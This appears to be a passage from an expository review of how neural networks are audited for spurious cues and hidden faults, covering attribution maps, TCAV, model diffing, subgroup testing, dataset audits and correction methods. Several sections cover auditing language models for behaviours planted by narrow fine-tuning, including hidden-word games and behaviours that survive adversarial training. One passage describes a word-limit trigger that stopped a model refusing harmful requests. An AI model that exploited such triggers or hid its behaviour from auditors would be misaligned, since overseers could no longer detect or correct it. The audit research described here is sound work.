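All four methods marked the tag reasonably well when it was in the picture. Guided Backpropagation did best, probably because it outlines sharp edges, such as those of a printed tag, regardless of what the network has learned. It also had the highest values in the other three columns, where lower is better.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of clean pictures do not reveal that a network is faulty, since a tag that isn't in the picture contributes nothing to the answer. However, for three of the methods, the maps of the faulty and healthy networks resembled each other only weakly, so the fault may have left some trace. But two healthy networks trained from different random starts might also produce maps that differ this much. The engineer in the example also has no healthy network to use for comparison.

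False alarms were common. With the dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps resembled the ideal map more closely for healthy networks (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71). An auditor who saw the tag marked on a map could not have inferred that the network relied on it. A healthy network has had little reason to learn to ignore an unfamiliar tag, so the tag may shift its output slightly without changing its answer. A map that shows only the relative importance of each part can make that small shift look like a serious fault.

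*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes planting coughs in the training data for a network that recognises emotions in speech. The explanations located the coughs well, with an average AUC of 0.92, where guessing would score 0.5. For a network without this fault, the explanation of one recording of happy speech mostly marked the word "great", but it also gave some weight to the cough, probably because the training data contained very few coughs. The paper claims that its explanations would expose the fault to a developer who didn't know about it. That is plausible if the developer listens to recordings with coughs, but a developer could also wrongly suspect the network without the fault.

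The maps mostly failed to show the blur, even in pictures that contained it. Across the three datasets, the known-cue values ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, while the false alarm values ranged from 0.33 to 0.73. Because the maps did not clearly mark the background, knowing about the blur would not have helped an auditor much.

### Concepts and training examples

A radiologist marked the parts of the hand that doctors inspect to judge a child's development, such as the finger joints and the wrist. Adebayo and colleagues then used TCAV to test whether the networks relied on these clinical concepts and on the planted cues. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur, and it was less prone to false alarms than the maps.

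The team then compared the scores for the clinical concepts alone and found no significant difference between faulty and healthy networks for any of the three planted cues. An auditor who tested every part of the hand but not the tag would therefore find no sign of the tag.

Methods that propose their own concepts, like the one Vitry and colleagues use to rank patches of pictures, avoid this problem only if the cue becomes a separate candidate. Adebayo and colleagues tried several programs for dividing pictures into segments, which is the first step in an automatic version of TCAV. The programs isolated the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of the test pictures and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

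Influence functions had a different weakness. When the test picture contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training pictures for a faulty network contained it too, which could alert an attentive auditor. But a common check on such rankings, counting how many of the top-ranked pictures share the test picture's class, made the faulty networks look better. Every tagged training picture was in the pre-puberty class, so a ranking that matched pictures by tag also appeared to match them by stage of development. An auditor who relied on this check might therefore trust a faulty network more.

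### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. The team told some of them explicitly about possible spurious cues and left the others uninformed. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training examples or, in the control condition, only the classifier's predictions. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median answers were:

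| Explanation | Healthy, uninformed | Healthy, informed | Faulty, uninformed | Faulty, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Uninformed participants did not conclusively reject the faulty classifier in any condition. Among informed participants, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected it. People who knew what to look for could probably check its TCAV score directly, but they still had to interpret a map.

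The explanations had some effect on uninformed people. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, their median rating was 3 for the faulty classifier and 4 for the healthy one, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The difference from this control condition was statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an engineer who is undecided about a faulty medical network may still put it into use. The training examples lowered the ratings of both classifiers equally, so they created doubt without helping people tell the two apart.

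This study's findings may not generalise far. Only 51 of the participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had little or no familiarity with the subject, so specialists might have done better. The experiments covered only images, the methods are older than the sparse autoencoders now common for language models, and the cues were artificial and appeared in a single class.

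A poor explanation can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes another experiment with huskies and wolves, which included a control that Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment lacked. Some participants saw uninformative explanations, to test whether having something extra to look at makes people more attentive. The classifier was wrong on half of the examples, so participants could not predict its answers just by recognising the animal. Those who saw the uninformative explanations predicted the classifier's answers less well than people who saw none.

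### Why the source tag came to light

These results seem to conflict with the discovery of the unsuspected source tag in the horse pictures, but the conditions differed. About a fifth of the horse pictures contained the tag, so Lapuschkin and colleagues were likely to see maps of pictures with it. The cause-for-concern measure applies to cases where the auditor sees only pictures without the spurious cue.

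If a share $p$ of the pictures contains a cue, the chance that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen pictures contains it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a cue appears in 20% of the pictures, an auditor who inspects ten maps has an 89% chance of seeing it. If it appears in only 2%, the chance falls to 18%, and the auditor would have to inspect 35 maps to have an even chance. Sorting all the maps automatically, as SpRAy does, removes this limit, but the maps with the cue still have to form a recognisable group. Such a method is therefore best at finding visible cues that occur often in the pictures being audited, such as the plain strips of sky in the aeroplane pictures.

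Some explanations use newly generated images instead of existing ones. *DEXTER* (2025) uses an image generator to produce pictures of the features that matter most to a classifier. For one network's "dog sled" class, none of the five most important features included a sled. A reader would find this odd even without prior suspicion, because the class name makes it clear that a sled should be there. A wrong cue would be easier to miss if it appeared alongside the right ones. In DEXTER's user study, 100 participants judged how well the explanations matched what the classifier focused on, so the study doesn't establish how often people would notice such a fault.

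### Information that people do not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations often do contain evidence of an unknown cue, but in a form people don't perceive. Their main change to the experiment is replacing the human auditor with a second network, which classifies each explanation as coming from a faulty or a healthy model. The Explainer Divergence Score is this network's accuracy on models it has not seen before, where 50% is chance.

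The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier sees equal numbers of explanations from both groups, its average loss in bits is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(\text{faulty},\ \text{healthy}) + \text{the classifier's own error}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is 0 if the two groups of explanations are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. With a perfect classifier, the last term would be zero and the loss would measure exactly how much the explanations reveal. In practice the term is rarely zero, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

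The researchers trained models to recognise shapes in dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-generated pictures. The cue was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole picture. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 healthy models. They then trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each.

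| Dataset and cue | Integrated Gradients | Influential training examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier recognised faulty models at least 98% of the time from attribution maps of clean pictures whose classes had nothing to do with the cue. These maps show no obvious sign of a fault. On dSprites, the classifier recognised faulty models only 59% to 69% of the time. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that learning a shortcut for one class can change how a network extracts features for all the others.

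They also criticise the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. In their test with artificial attribution maps, the known-cue value was 1.000 for ideal maps, which mark exactly the right area, and 0.965 for pure noise. The measure therefore barely distinguished a perfect method from a useless one. But Adebayo and colleagues found a similarity of almost zero between two random images, so the two teams presumably prepared their maps differently. The values in the original experiments also ranged from 0.13 to 0.88. The criticism is a good reason to compare any such value with one for random maps, but it doesn't show that the original results were wrong.

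The reply also doesn't show that an auditor could discover an unknown cue. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each cue, using explanations from 140 models labelled faulty or healthy. An auditor with a single model and no suspected cue has no such labelled examples. It would be more useful to know whether a classifier trained on squares and stripes can recognise a model that relies on something else. Simple shapes are also very different from chest X-rays, where differences between patients and scanners could hide a faint trace of a cue.

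### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Language models offer a kind of comparison that the engineer with the arthritis network did not have, because developers usually keep the model from before fine-tuning. Model diffing is the study of what changed between the two versions. One such method is the Activation Difference Lens, which *Diff Mining* (2026) discusses as closely related to its own approach. The lens runs both versions on the same random web texts and averages the difference between their activations at each of the first five positions. For position $j$ and $N$ texts, with $h$ standing for the activations of a middle layer, this is

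$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h_j^{\text{after}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x_i)\big]$$

Although the texts have nothing to do with the fine-tuning data, the words that the developers of the lens got from the average difference often pointed to the subject of the training. For a model that had learned false baking tips, the words included "Cake" and "Culinary". Steering the model with this difference while it answered unrelated questions made its answers resemble the fine-tuning data.

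The developers tested the lens on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others had learned to give bad medical or financial advice. One had learned to favor cats from lists of numbers, and several played a game in which they had to hide a word. An automated investigator based on GPT-5 received the translated differences and some of the steered text, and had to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. For comparison, a second investigator could only chat with the models. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. A 2 generally required identifying the broad subject, and a 4 required important details.

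| Investigator | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 interactions with the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences alone | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 interactions | 39% | 1% |

This is closer to discovery than most of the image experiments, because nobody told the investigator what to look for. The method also worked without any text on the subject of the training. But an investigator who learns that a model was trained on baking still has to find out that the baking advice is wrong. For three of the six models trained on bad advice, the differences alone did not reliably reveal that anything was wrong.

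### Why the traces may fade

The developers of the lens think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every document in a narrow dataset shares a subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject constantly, even at the start of an unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the corresponding part from the original model. The fine-tuned models then did worse on the fine-tuning data, but two of the three models they examined did better on general text, as expected if the trace helped only with the narrow data.

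The traces weakened when the team added general web text to the 40,000 documents about a false fact. Even one web text for every ten documents made the traces much fainter, and with equal numbers, no investigator achieved an average grade above 2. The models also learned the false facts less thoroughly, especially the smallest Llama model, which may explain part of the effect. The other two models lost much less of the false belief, so the traces can fade while most of the belief remains.

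Ordinary fine-tuning for chat, which covers a broad mix of subjects, left little or no trace. The developers therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models do not represent real ones well. *Diff Mining* cites the same warning against using them as realistic tests for auditors.

In the experiment, the traces had mostly disappeared when there was one other example for every suspect one. In the Dolci preference data, many of the groups behind rare behaviours contained only about 0.1% of the pairs, or roughly one suspect pair for every thousand others. The method is therefore much better suited to finding a flaw that affects a whole narrow dataset, such as a batch of bad medical advice, than a small pattern in a broad one.

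*AuditBench* (2026) reports weaker results for tools that read activations. It also uses an automated investigator, which makes ten guesses about a model's hidden behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right. For models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents and then undergone adversarial training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In another group of models, the rate stayed at about 34%. The best tools that needed no access to activations did better overall. The gain of nearly seven points is useful but much smaller than the gap between 39% and 91%, though the two experiments graded success differently.

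Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results too. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), they can help uncover mislabelled examples and other defects in a dataset, and they show promise when data is scarce or corrupted. But they often fail on data that differs from their training data.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) aims to find "unknown unknowns". A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for two models, so researchers can look for features that only one model has. The paper recommends the method as a first step in an investigation and says researchers must then check the findings with other methods. This is reasonable because a search through thousands of features will usually turn up something that looks suspicious.

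Human auditors do not find hidden faults reliably either. *Diff Mining* describes a competition in which teams had to uncover a model's 52 hidden biases, and some failed after tens of hours of work. Bhalla and colleagues found unexpected groups in Dolci, which is stronger evidence that faults can be discovered in broad data, because nobody had planted those faults.

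## What can be debugged without looking inside

Pfungst exposed Clever Hans by controlling what the horse could see and counting the right answers. An auditor can test a network in the same way, by choosing the inputs and comparing the outputs. Some researchers prefer this to explanation even when they have full access to the model. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote lists reliabilism among the alternatives to explanation in medicine. Reliabilists hold that doctors may trust a model that has proved reliably right, even if nobody knows how it reaches its answers. Doctors already prescribe some drugs that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

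### The case for testing alone

Testing measures the harm itself. If a model misses more cancers in women than in men, counting the missed cancers shows how many more. An attribution map shows only which parts of each picture contributed to the answer, and it may be wrong about that. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that audits using only a system's outputs produce results that are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves.

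Explanations can also create false confidence in a model. *To explain or not to explain?*, a 2022 article on software that supports clinical decisions, cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. It adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) warns that when a model proves unstable or unfair in use, people often turn to explanations to restore their confidence in it, but the explanations may be unstable too.

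Builders can't assume that a readable model is fair, so they still need to test it. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) compares two models in a simulation of gender bias. The readable one, a logistic regression, had a gap of 0.256 on a measure where 0 means no difference between the groups. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read, had a gap of 0.055, small enough to be due to chance. One simulation can't show that readable models are usually more biased.

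### Counting errors by group

The simplest method is subgroup testing: sorting the test examples by some attribute and calculating the accuracy for each group. The best-known case is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified people's gender from photographs. They collected pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by gender and skin tone. Overall, the programs misclassified 6% to 12% of the faces, but the error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

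Sorting by gender alone or skin tone alone would have shown smaller gaps. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) reports that disparities in chest X-ray models can also widen where attributes intersect, for example among Black women. It raises a problem with the Fitzpatrick scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru and many later audits used. The scale's inventor did not design it as a general scale of skin tone, and researchers have questioned whether it gives valid and repeatable results.

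*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compares a medical imaging model with radiologists on five international datasets. It reports that the model has pronounced demographic biases and that such biases matter even when a model performs as well as people.

Subgroup testing can also reveal faults that nobody expected. Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* describes a December 2025 study in which a team led by Harvard Medical School tested four models that diagnose cancer from microscope slides of tissue, using samples from 20 types of cancer. The models' performance differed by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, they had trouble telling subtypes of lung cancer apart when the patient was male or African American, and subtypes of breast cancer when the patient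 was younger. The differences surprised the researchers, because human pathologists cannot normally tell a patient's demographics from a slide. The team found them by checking a standard list of attributes, without having to suspect a particular cue.

The team needed further analysis to look for the causes, and proposed three: some groups had fewer samples, some cancers were more common in certain groups, and the models used mutations that occur more often in some groups as a sign of the type of cancer. Caruso reports that retraining the models to emphasise differences between cancers and play down differences between demographic groups reduced the disparities by about 88%.

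### Holding a cue constant

Subgroup testing can also show whether a model relies on a suspected cue. The auditor sorts the examples into groups, or strata, within which the cue is the same, then checks whether the model can still do the task in each one.

*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) applied this to models that predict biomarkers from slides. A biomarker is a measurable property of a tumour, such as a gene mutation, that helps doctors choose a treatment. Predicting it from a slide could be faster and cheaper than a molecular test. The study covered more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer.

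One of its targets was a mutation in the BRAF gene. The mutation often occurs together with microsatellite instability (MSI), an accumulation of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A model can therefore predict the mutation by recognising signs of MSI. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and 100 of those have the mutation, compared with 40 of the other 800. A model that detects only MSI correctly flags 71% of the tumours with the mutation and wrongly flags 12% of those without it, which gives an AUC of

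$$\frac{1 + 0.71 - 0.12}{2} \approx 0.80$$

The same model gives all 200 tumours with MSI the same score, so its AUC among them is 0.5, no better than guessing. Its AUC is also 0.5 among the other 800.

University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that the cancer models' accuracy fell substantially when researchers measured it only on high-grade breast cancers, or only on tumours with MSI. The researchers also compared the models with a much simpler predictor, the tumour's grade, which pathologists already assign from the appearance of the cells. On some tasks the models scored just over 80% and the grade alone about 75%, so most of the models' accuracy on those tasks could be had from the grade.

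Accuracy can also fall within a stratum because the remaining cases are harder or too few for the model to learn from. The comparison with tumour grade avoids part of this problem, since it does not depend on dividing the patients into strata. In the reviews published with *Confounding factors and biases abound*, one referee suggested that differences between patient populations could explain some of the results. Another asked whether the two modelling approaches, SlideGraph and CLAM, were at fault. The researchers pointed to further analyses, including some that used features from larger pretrained models.

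### Changing one attribute at a time

Groups of real people differ in many ways at once. Paired testing avoids this by giving the model two versions of the same input that differ in a single attribute, as the hiring study did by changing only the names on résumés. If $x_i^A$ and $x_i^B$ are the two versions of résumé $i$, and $f$ is 1 for an interview and 0 for a rejection, the effect of the attribute over $N$ résumés is

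$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x_i^B) - f(x_i^A)\big]$$

Suppose the model accepts both versions of 400 résumés and rejects both versions of 500. It accepts only version A of 30 others and only version B of the remaining 70. The interview rates are then 43% for version A and 47% for version B, a gap of 4 percentage points. If the name made no difference, the 100 résumés with differing decisions should split about evenly. A split of 70 to 30 is four standard deviations from even, so it would be very unlikely. With two separate groups of 1,000 applicants, the same gap would be less than two standard deviations from zero and could easily be chance.

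The method suits names and other attributes that are easy to change. Nobody can change a patient's age in an X-ray and leave everything else the same. A gap of zero also rules out bias only from the signal the auditor changed. A model that ignores names may still react to the college or neighbourhood on a résumé.

### Auditing the data before training

An auditor who has the training data can look for bias before anyone trains a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It gives each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the clinic, two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability measures how well a network can infer the attribute from the input. A dangerous shortcut needs both, because a network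 can't use the name of a clinic that leaves no trace in the image and gains nothing from a visible tag that is unrelated to the diagnosis.

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the label $Y$:

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. In the earlier example of two equally large sets of scans, 80% of the hospital's scans and 5% of the clinic's showed pneumonia. The uncertainty about the diagnosis is 0.98 bits if a scan's source is unknown and 0.50 bits on average if it is known. The utility is the difference, 0.48 bits, so knowing the source removes about half of the uncertainty. Drenkow and colleagues also rescale the score and correct it for chance.

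To measure detectability, the team trains a second network to predict the attribute from the input and calculates the mutual information between its predictions $\hat A$ and the true values. The team repeats this with different parts of the data held out, so that the prediction for each example comes from a network that was not trained on it.

The label can distort this measurement. In the pneumonia example, 94% of the sick patients come from the hospital, so a network could guess the source from the lungs alone, even if both places took scans in exactly the same way. When the label affects the input, as disease affects a scan, the team therefore trains separate networks for sick and healthy patients. It does not separate the cases when the label depends on the input, because doing so could create a false link. For example, if two unrelated conditions can both cause death, then among patients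 who died, those without the first condition are more likely to have had the second.

### Image size and year in skin pictures

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin pictures, after excluding those with incomplete records. The task was to tell malignant lesions from harmless ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
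| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes with the highest scores describe the picture rather than the patient. The team had resized every picture to the same dimensions, yet a network could still infer the original ones. Image size probably indicates which camera or clinic the picture came from. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes how this can happen when a dataset combines pictures from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic. The clinics use different cameras, and the cancer clinic often puts a ruler next to a tumour to track its growth. A model can then learn to associate the ruler and the camera with cancer, but neither association helps it assess a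 smartphone picture.

A utility of 0.05 is low, about that of a yes-or-no cue that agrees with the label 63% of the time in a dataset with equal numbers of malignant and harmless lesions. To find out how much harm such a cue could do, Drenkow and colleagues planted an artificial mark in the pictures and varied how often it agreed with the label. They then tested the trained models on pictures where the mark always indicated the wrong class. When the mark had the same utility as image size and year, the AUC dropped by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the mark was fully detectable and a real camera would rarely point to the wrong diagnosis every time.

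The method also works for text and tables. Experts had labelled 5,201 excerpts from medical records for stigmatizing language about patients. For two of the three tasks on this dataset, clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex. Relying on specialty could still disadvantage some groups, because all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black. In a third dataset, from intensive care, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature.

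High scores only identify candidates, since legitimate features such as webbed feet would score highly too. The scores seem to point to real risks, at least for cues that researchers planted themselves. *Data AUDIT* (2023) describes tests with hundreds of trained models in which an earlier version of the method reliably identified artefacts that were almost invisible to people.

### Attributes that nobody recorded

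A data audit can score only the attributes that someone has recorded. The ISIC 2019 records do not list the coloured patches, for example, so G-AUDIT cannot score the patches until someone marks which pictures contain them.

Utility can also be zero for a group on which the model performs badly. If only 2% of the pictures show dark skin, and lesions are malignant at the same rate in those pictures as in the rest, skin colour doesn't help predict the label. The network may still do badly on dark skin because it was trained on so few examples. The zero for skin colour in the table therefore means that skin colour is an unlikely shortcut, but the data may still be inadequate for dark-skinned patients.

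Subgroup tests need recorded attributes too. All five datasets in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* include sex and age, but only two include race, and the study had to leave out patients with incomplete demographic records. The tests also need enough patients in each group. If a model is right for 80% of a group, the usual margin of error is about 2 percentage points with 1,600 patients, 8 points with 100 and 16 points with 25. Sorting 10,000 patients by two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and ten hospitals produces 400 groups averaging 25 patients each, so a 10-point gap in one of them would be hard to tell from chance.

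Some faults appear only with a particular trigger, such as the word limit that stopped OLMo 2 from refusing harmful requests. If only one in 10,000 harmful requests contained such a limit, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of including at least one. An auditor could test thousands of requests without finding the fault, unless they guessed that word limits mattered.

A test is also flawed if the outcomes it uses are flawed. The network that researchers set aside in the asthma case would probably have passed a test on asthmatic patients, because few of those patients died.

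### A model's stated reasons

Language models can describe their own reasoning in words, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that these descriptions tend not to be faithful to how the models reach their decisions. They are therefore not a reliable substitute for other kinds of explanation.

Newer evidence comes from the hiring study, in which Claude 4 Sonnet didn't mention race or gender in any of the 63 reversed decisions. If it had mentioned them 5% of the time on average, the chance of this result would be only about 4%. Training shapes the written reasons too, and people who make a prejudiced decision seldom write down the prejudice. An auditor can still use the reasons as leads. If a model cites the applicant's neighbourhood, the auditor can change the neighbourhood and run the model again. If the model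 doesn't mention the neighbourhood, the auditor still doesn't know whether it affects the decision.

A provider can also design explanations that make harmful decisions look acceptable.

### Grades of access

How far an auditor can trace a fault depends on what the developer makes available. Between black-box and white-box access, Casper and colleagues place grey-box access, which gives an auditor some internal information. They use the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how developers built and used the model, including the training data. Applied to flawed data, these kinds of access allow the following:

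| Access | Diagnosis it allows |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Measuring gaps between groups; testing a suspected cue by changing or covering it |
| Probabilities of the outputs | Detecting a cue that shifts the model's confidence without changing its answer |
| Gradients, activations and weights | Making gradient-based attribution maps; finding concept directions and features; fine-tuning the model to bring out hidden abilities |
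| Training data | Finding wrong labels, harmful content and risky attributes |
| Training data and weights | Estimating which examples are responsible for a behaviour |
| Earlier versions and training recipes | Finding the stage of training that introduced a behaviour; retraining without the suspected examples |

Probabilities matter because many decisions have a cut-off. If changing the name on a résumé lowers the probability of an interview from 70% to 60%, the answer is still "yes", and a test that compares only the final answers would miss the effect on that résumé.

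Someone with access to a model may not have access to its training data, or vice versa. A hospital that has the training data could run G-AUDIT without the weights. An auditor with only the weights might discover that a network relies on a source tag, but could not look up which training photographs led to this.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that testing a model from the outside is not enough. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors choose those that seem relevant and can miss failures unlike the ones they expect. Tests can reveal faults, but no finite number of them can prove that there are none. Outside testing also treats the whole system as one unit. If a separate filter blocks offensive answers, for example, the auditor may not notice that the model behind it still produces them. Developers who know the tests in advance can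 also make the model pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

Testing also gives little guidance on repair. Its main remedy is further training on the examples the model got wrong, which may correct those errors without changing the rule that produced them. With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, and sometimes trace a failure to a specific part of the network.

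Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who has only the outputs can try many conversations and look for signs of this. An auditor who also has the activations can check whether a classifier can predict the user's politics from them. If it can't, the chatbot probably isn't adapting its answers. But a capable language model will nearly always represent something as obvious as a stated political view, so this test will rarely rule out adaptation. And finding the information in the activations wouldn't show that the model uses it.

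Later experiments only partly support the argument. Activation differences helped to identify narrow fine-tuning, but the best tools in *AuditBench* did not need activations. The language-model judge that performed best in Rosser and Lee's search for bad financial advice did not need them either. Access to the data may often be more useful than access to the weights for finding flaws in the data. Casper and colleagues themselves mention audits of widely used datasets that uncovered hateful and sexual content, including child abuse material, that others had overlooked.

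*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* largely agrees with the other paper but is more cautious. It argues that auditors need at least black-box access because this provides evidence about the actual system, and that black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access. It doesn't settle when an audit needs deeper access.

### Secrecy and security

Developers object that deeper access could expose trade secrets or let a model leak to people who would misuse it. Casper and colleagues report that Google, when lobbying on the European Union's draft AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

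Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection for developers who give auditors access to a model. Developers can let auditors run white-box analyses through a remote interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. They can also have auditors work in a secure room on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear facilities. Finally, contracts and laws can bind auditors to confidentiality, as in financial auditing. None of these is simple to arrange. An interface that returns certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that designing a secure and flexible remote interface is still an open research problem.

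Data is also sometimes kept private to protect the people in it. Drenkow and colleagues audited medical notes from Johns Hopkins for stigmatizing language, but Johns Hopkins could not release the notes because they contain identifiable information. The team plans to release its code instead, so that other hospitals can audit their own records.

### What full openness made possible

OLMo is a rare case in which outsiders have nearly everything. Its developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes the preference data, intermediate versions of the models, the training recipes and a standard set of tests. Ai2 (2026) describes how each of these helped Goodfire. Goodfire's researchers could use the individual preferred and rejected answers in Dolci to trace a change in behaviour to particular examples. With the recipes, they could repeat the training with one part changed, and with the published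 versions and tests, they could compare the result with the official model.

Leon Bergen, a researcher at Goodfire, told Ai2 that the team did not have to guess which part of the training caused an effect. With only the finished model, Goodfire could have measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, but could not have tested whether the preference examples were the cause.

Ai2 has an interest in presenting openness as useful, and the article covers only Goodfire's successes. But that openness also let Rosser and Lee test the limits of tracing, because their experiments needed both the model and its training documents.

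## Whether finding the fault leads to its repair

The fourth premise of the argument for insight is that knowing about a fault makes it possible to repair it. The evidence so far is mixed. Suppressing suspected concepts inside a network raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but deleting suspected training documents left most of OLMo 3's habits unchanged. A cleaner test starts with a cue the researchers know for certain, so a wrong diagnosis can't explain a failure. Delzer and Bender ran such a test in April 2026 on five ways of correcting image classifiers.

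### From a known cue to a correction

Four of the five methods need group labels, which record both a picture's class and whether it contains the cue.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) is the worst-group training that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds. It replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group the model handles worst:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \max_g \left[\hat R_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right]$$

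Here $\hat R_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, $n_g$ is the group's size, and $C$ is a constant. The second term gives small groups extra weight, because a model that fits them in training often fails on new examples. In practice, training uses all groups at every step and gradually increases the weight of those with high losses. The method also needs a strong penalty on large model weights, or an early end to training, to keep the model from memorising the training data.

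Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) changes only the last layer. It assumes that the network has learned to recognise the bird as well as the background, but gives the background too much weight in its answer. The builder assembles a set $B$ with the same number of pictures from every group and refits the last layer's weights $W$ to the activations $a_i$ that feed into it:

$$\min_W \sum_{i \in B} \ell(W a_i,\, y_i)$$

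The smallest group limits the size of this set.

The Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) methods use a concept direction $v$ for the cue. For a cue that is either present or absent, one way to get it is to subtract the average activations of pictures without the cue from those of pictures with it. All the pictures should come from one class, or the direction will also reflect the difference between the classes. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) then edits the activations $a$ of every picture:

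$$a' = a - \big(v \cdot (a - z)\big)\, v$$

This edit resembles the one Karvonen and Marks made to the hiring models. It sets every picture's value along $v$ to that of $z$, the average for pictures without the cue, whereas they used a midpoint between two groups. It also changes pictures that never had the cue, so it can do harm if $v$ overlaps with a feature the network needs.

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) leaves the activations alone and fine-tunes the network with a penalty for reacting to the cue:

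$$L + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a [m \cdot f(a)] \cdot v\big)^2$$

$L$ is the ordinary loss, $f(a)$ lists the class outputs, $m$ sets which classes the penalty covers, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The term in brackets is essentially the sensitivity that TCAV measures.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) adds pictures to the training data. An image generator alters each existing picture just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether the altered picture belongs to the new class. Suppose the generator darkens a watermark on a photograph of an unsmiling person, and the network's answer changes to "smiling". The teacher sees that the mouth is still unsmiling, so the altered picture is added to the training set with the label "not smiling". This adds examples of unsmiling people with dark watermarks, a group that was nearly empty. CFKD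 needs no group labels, and it can work even if the original data contains no examples of that group.

### Eight pictures in a group

Delzer and Bender used five sets of pictures:

- Squares, artificial images in which the class depends on the brightness of a small square and the cue is the brightness of the background
- Smiling, celebrity photographs in which the cue is how opaque a watermark is
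- Blond, celebrity photographs in which the cue is gender
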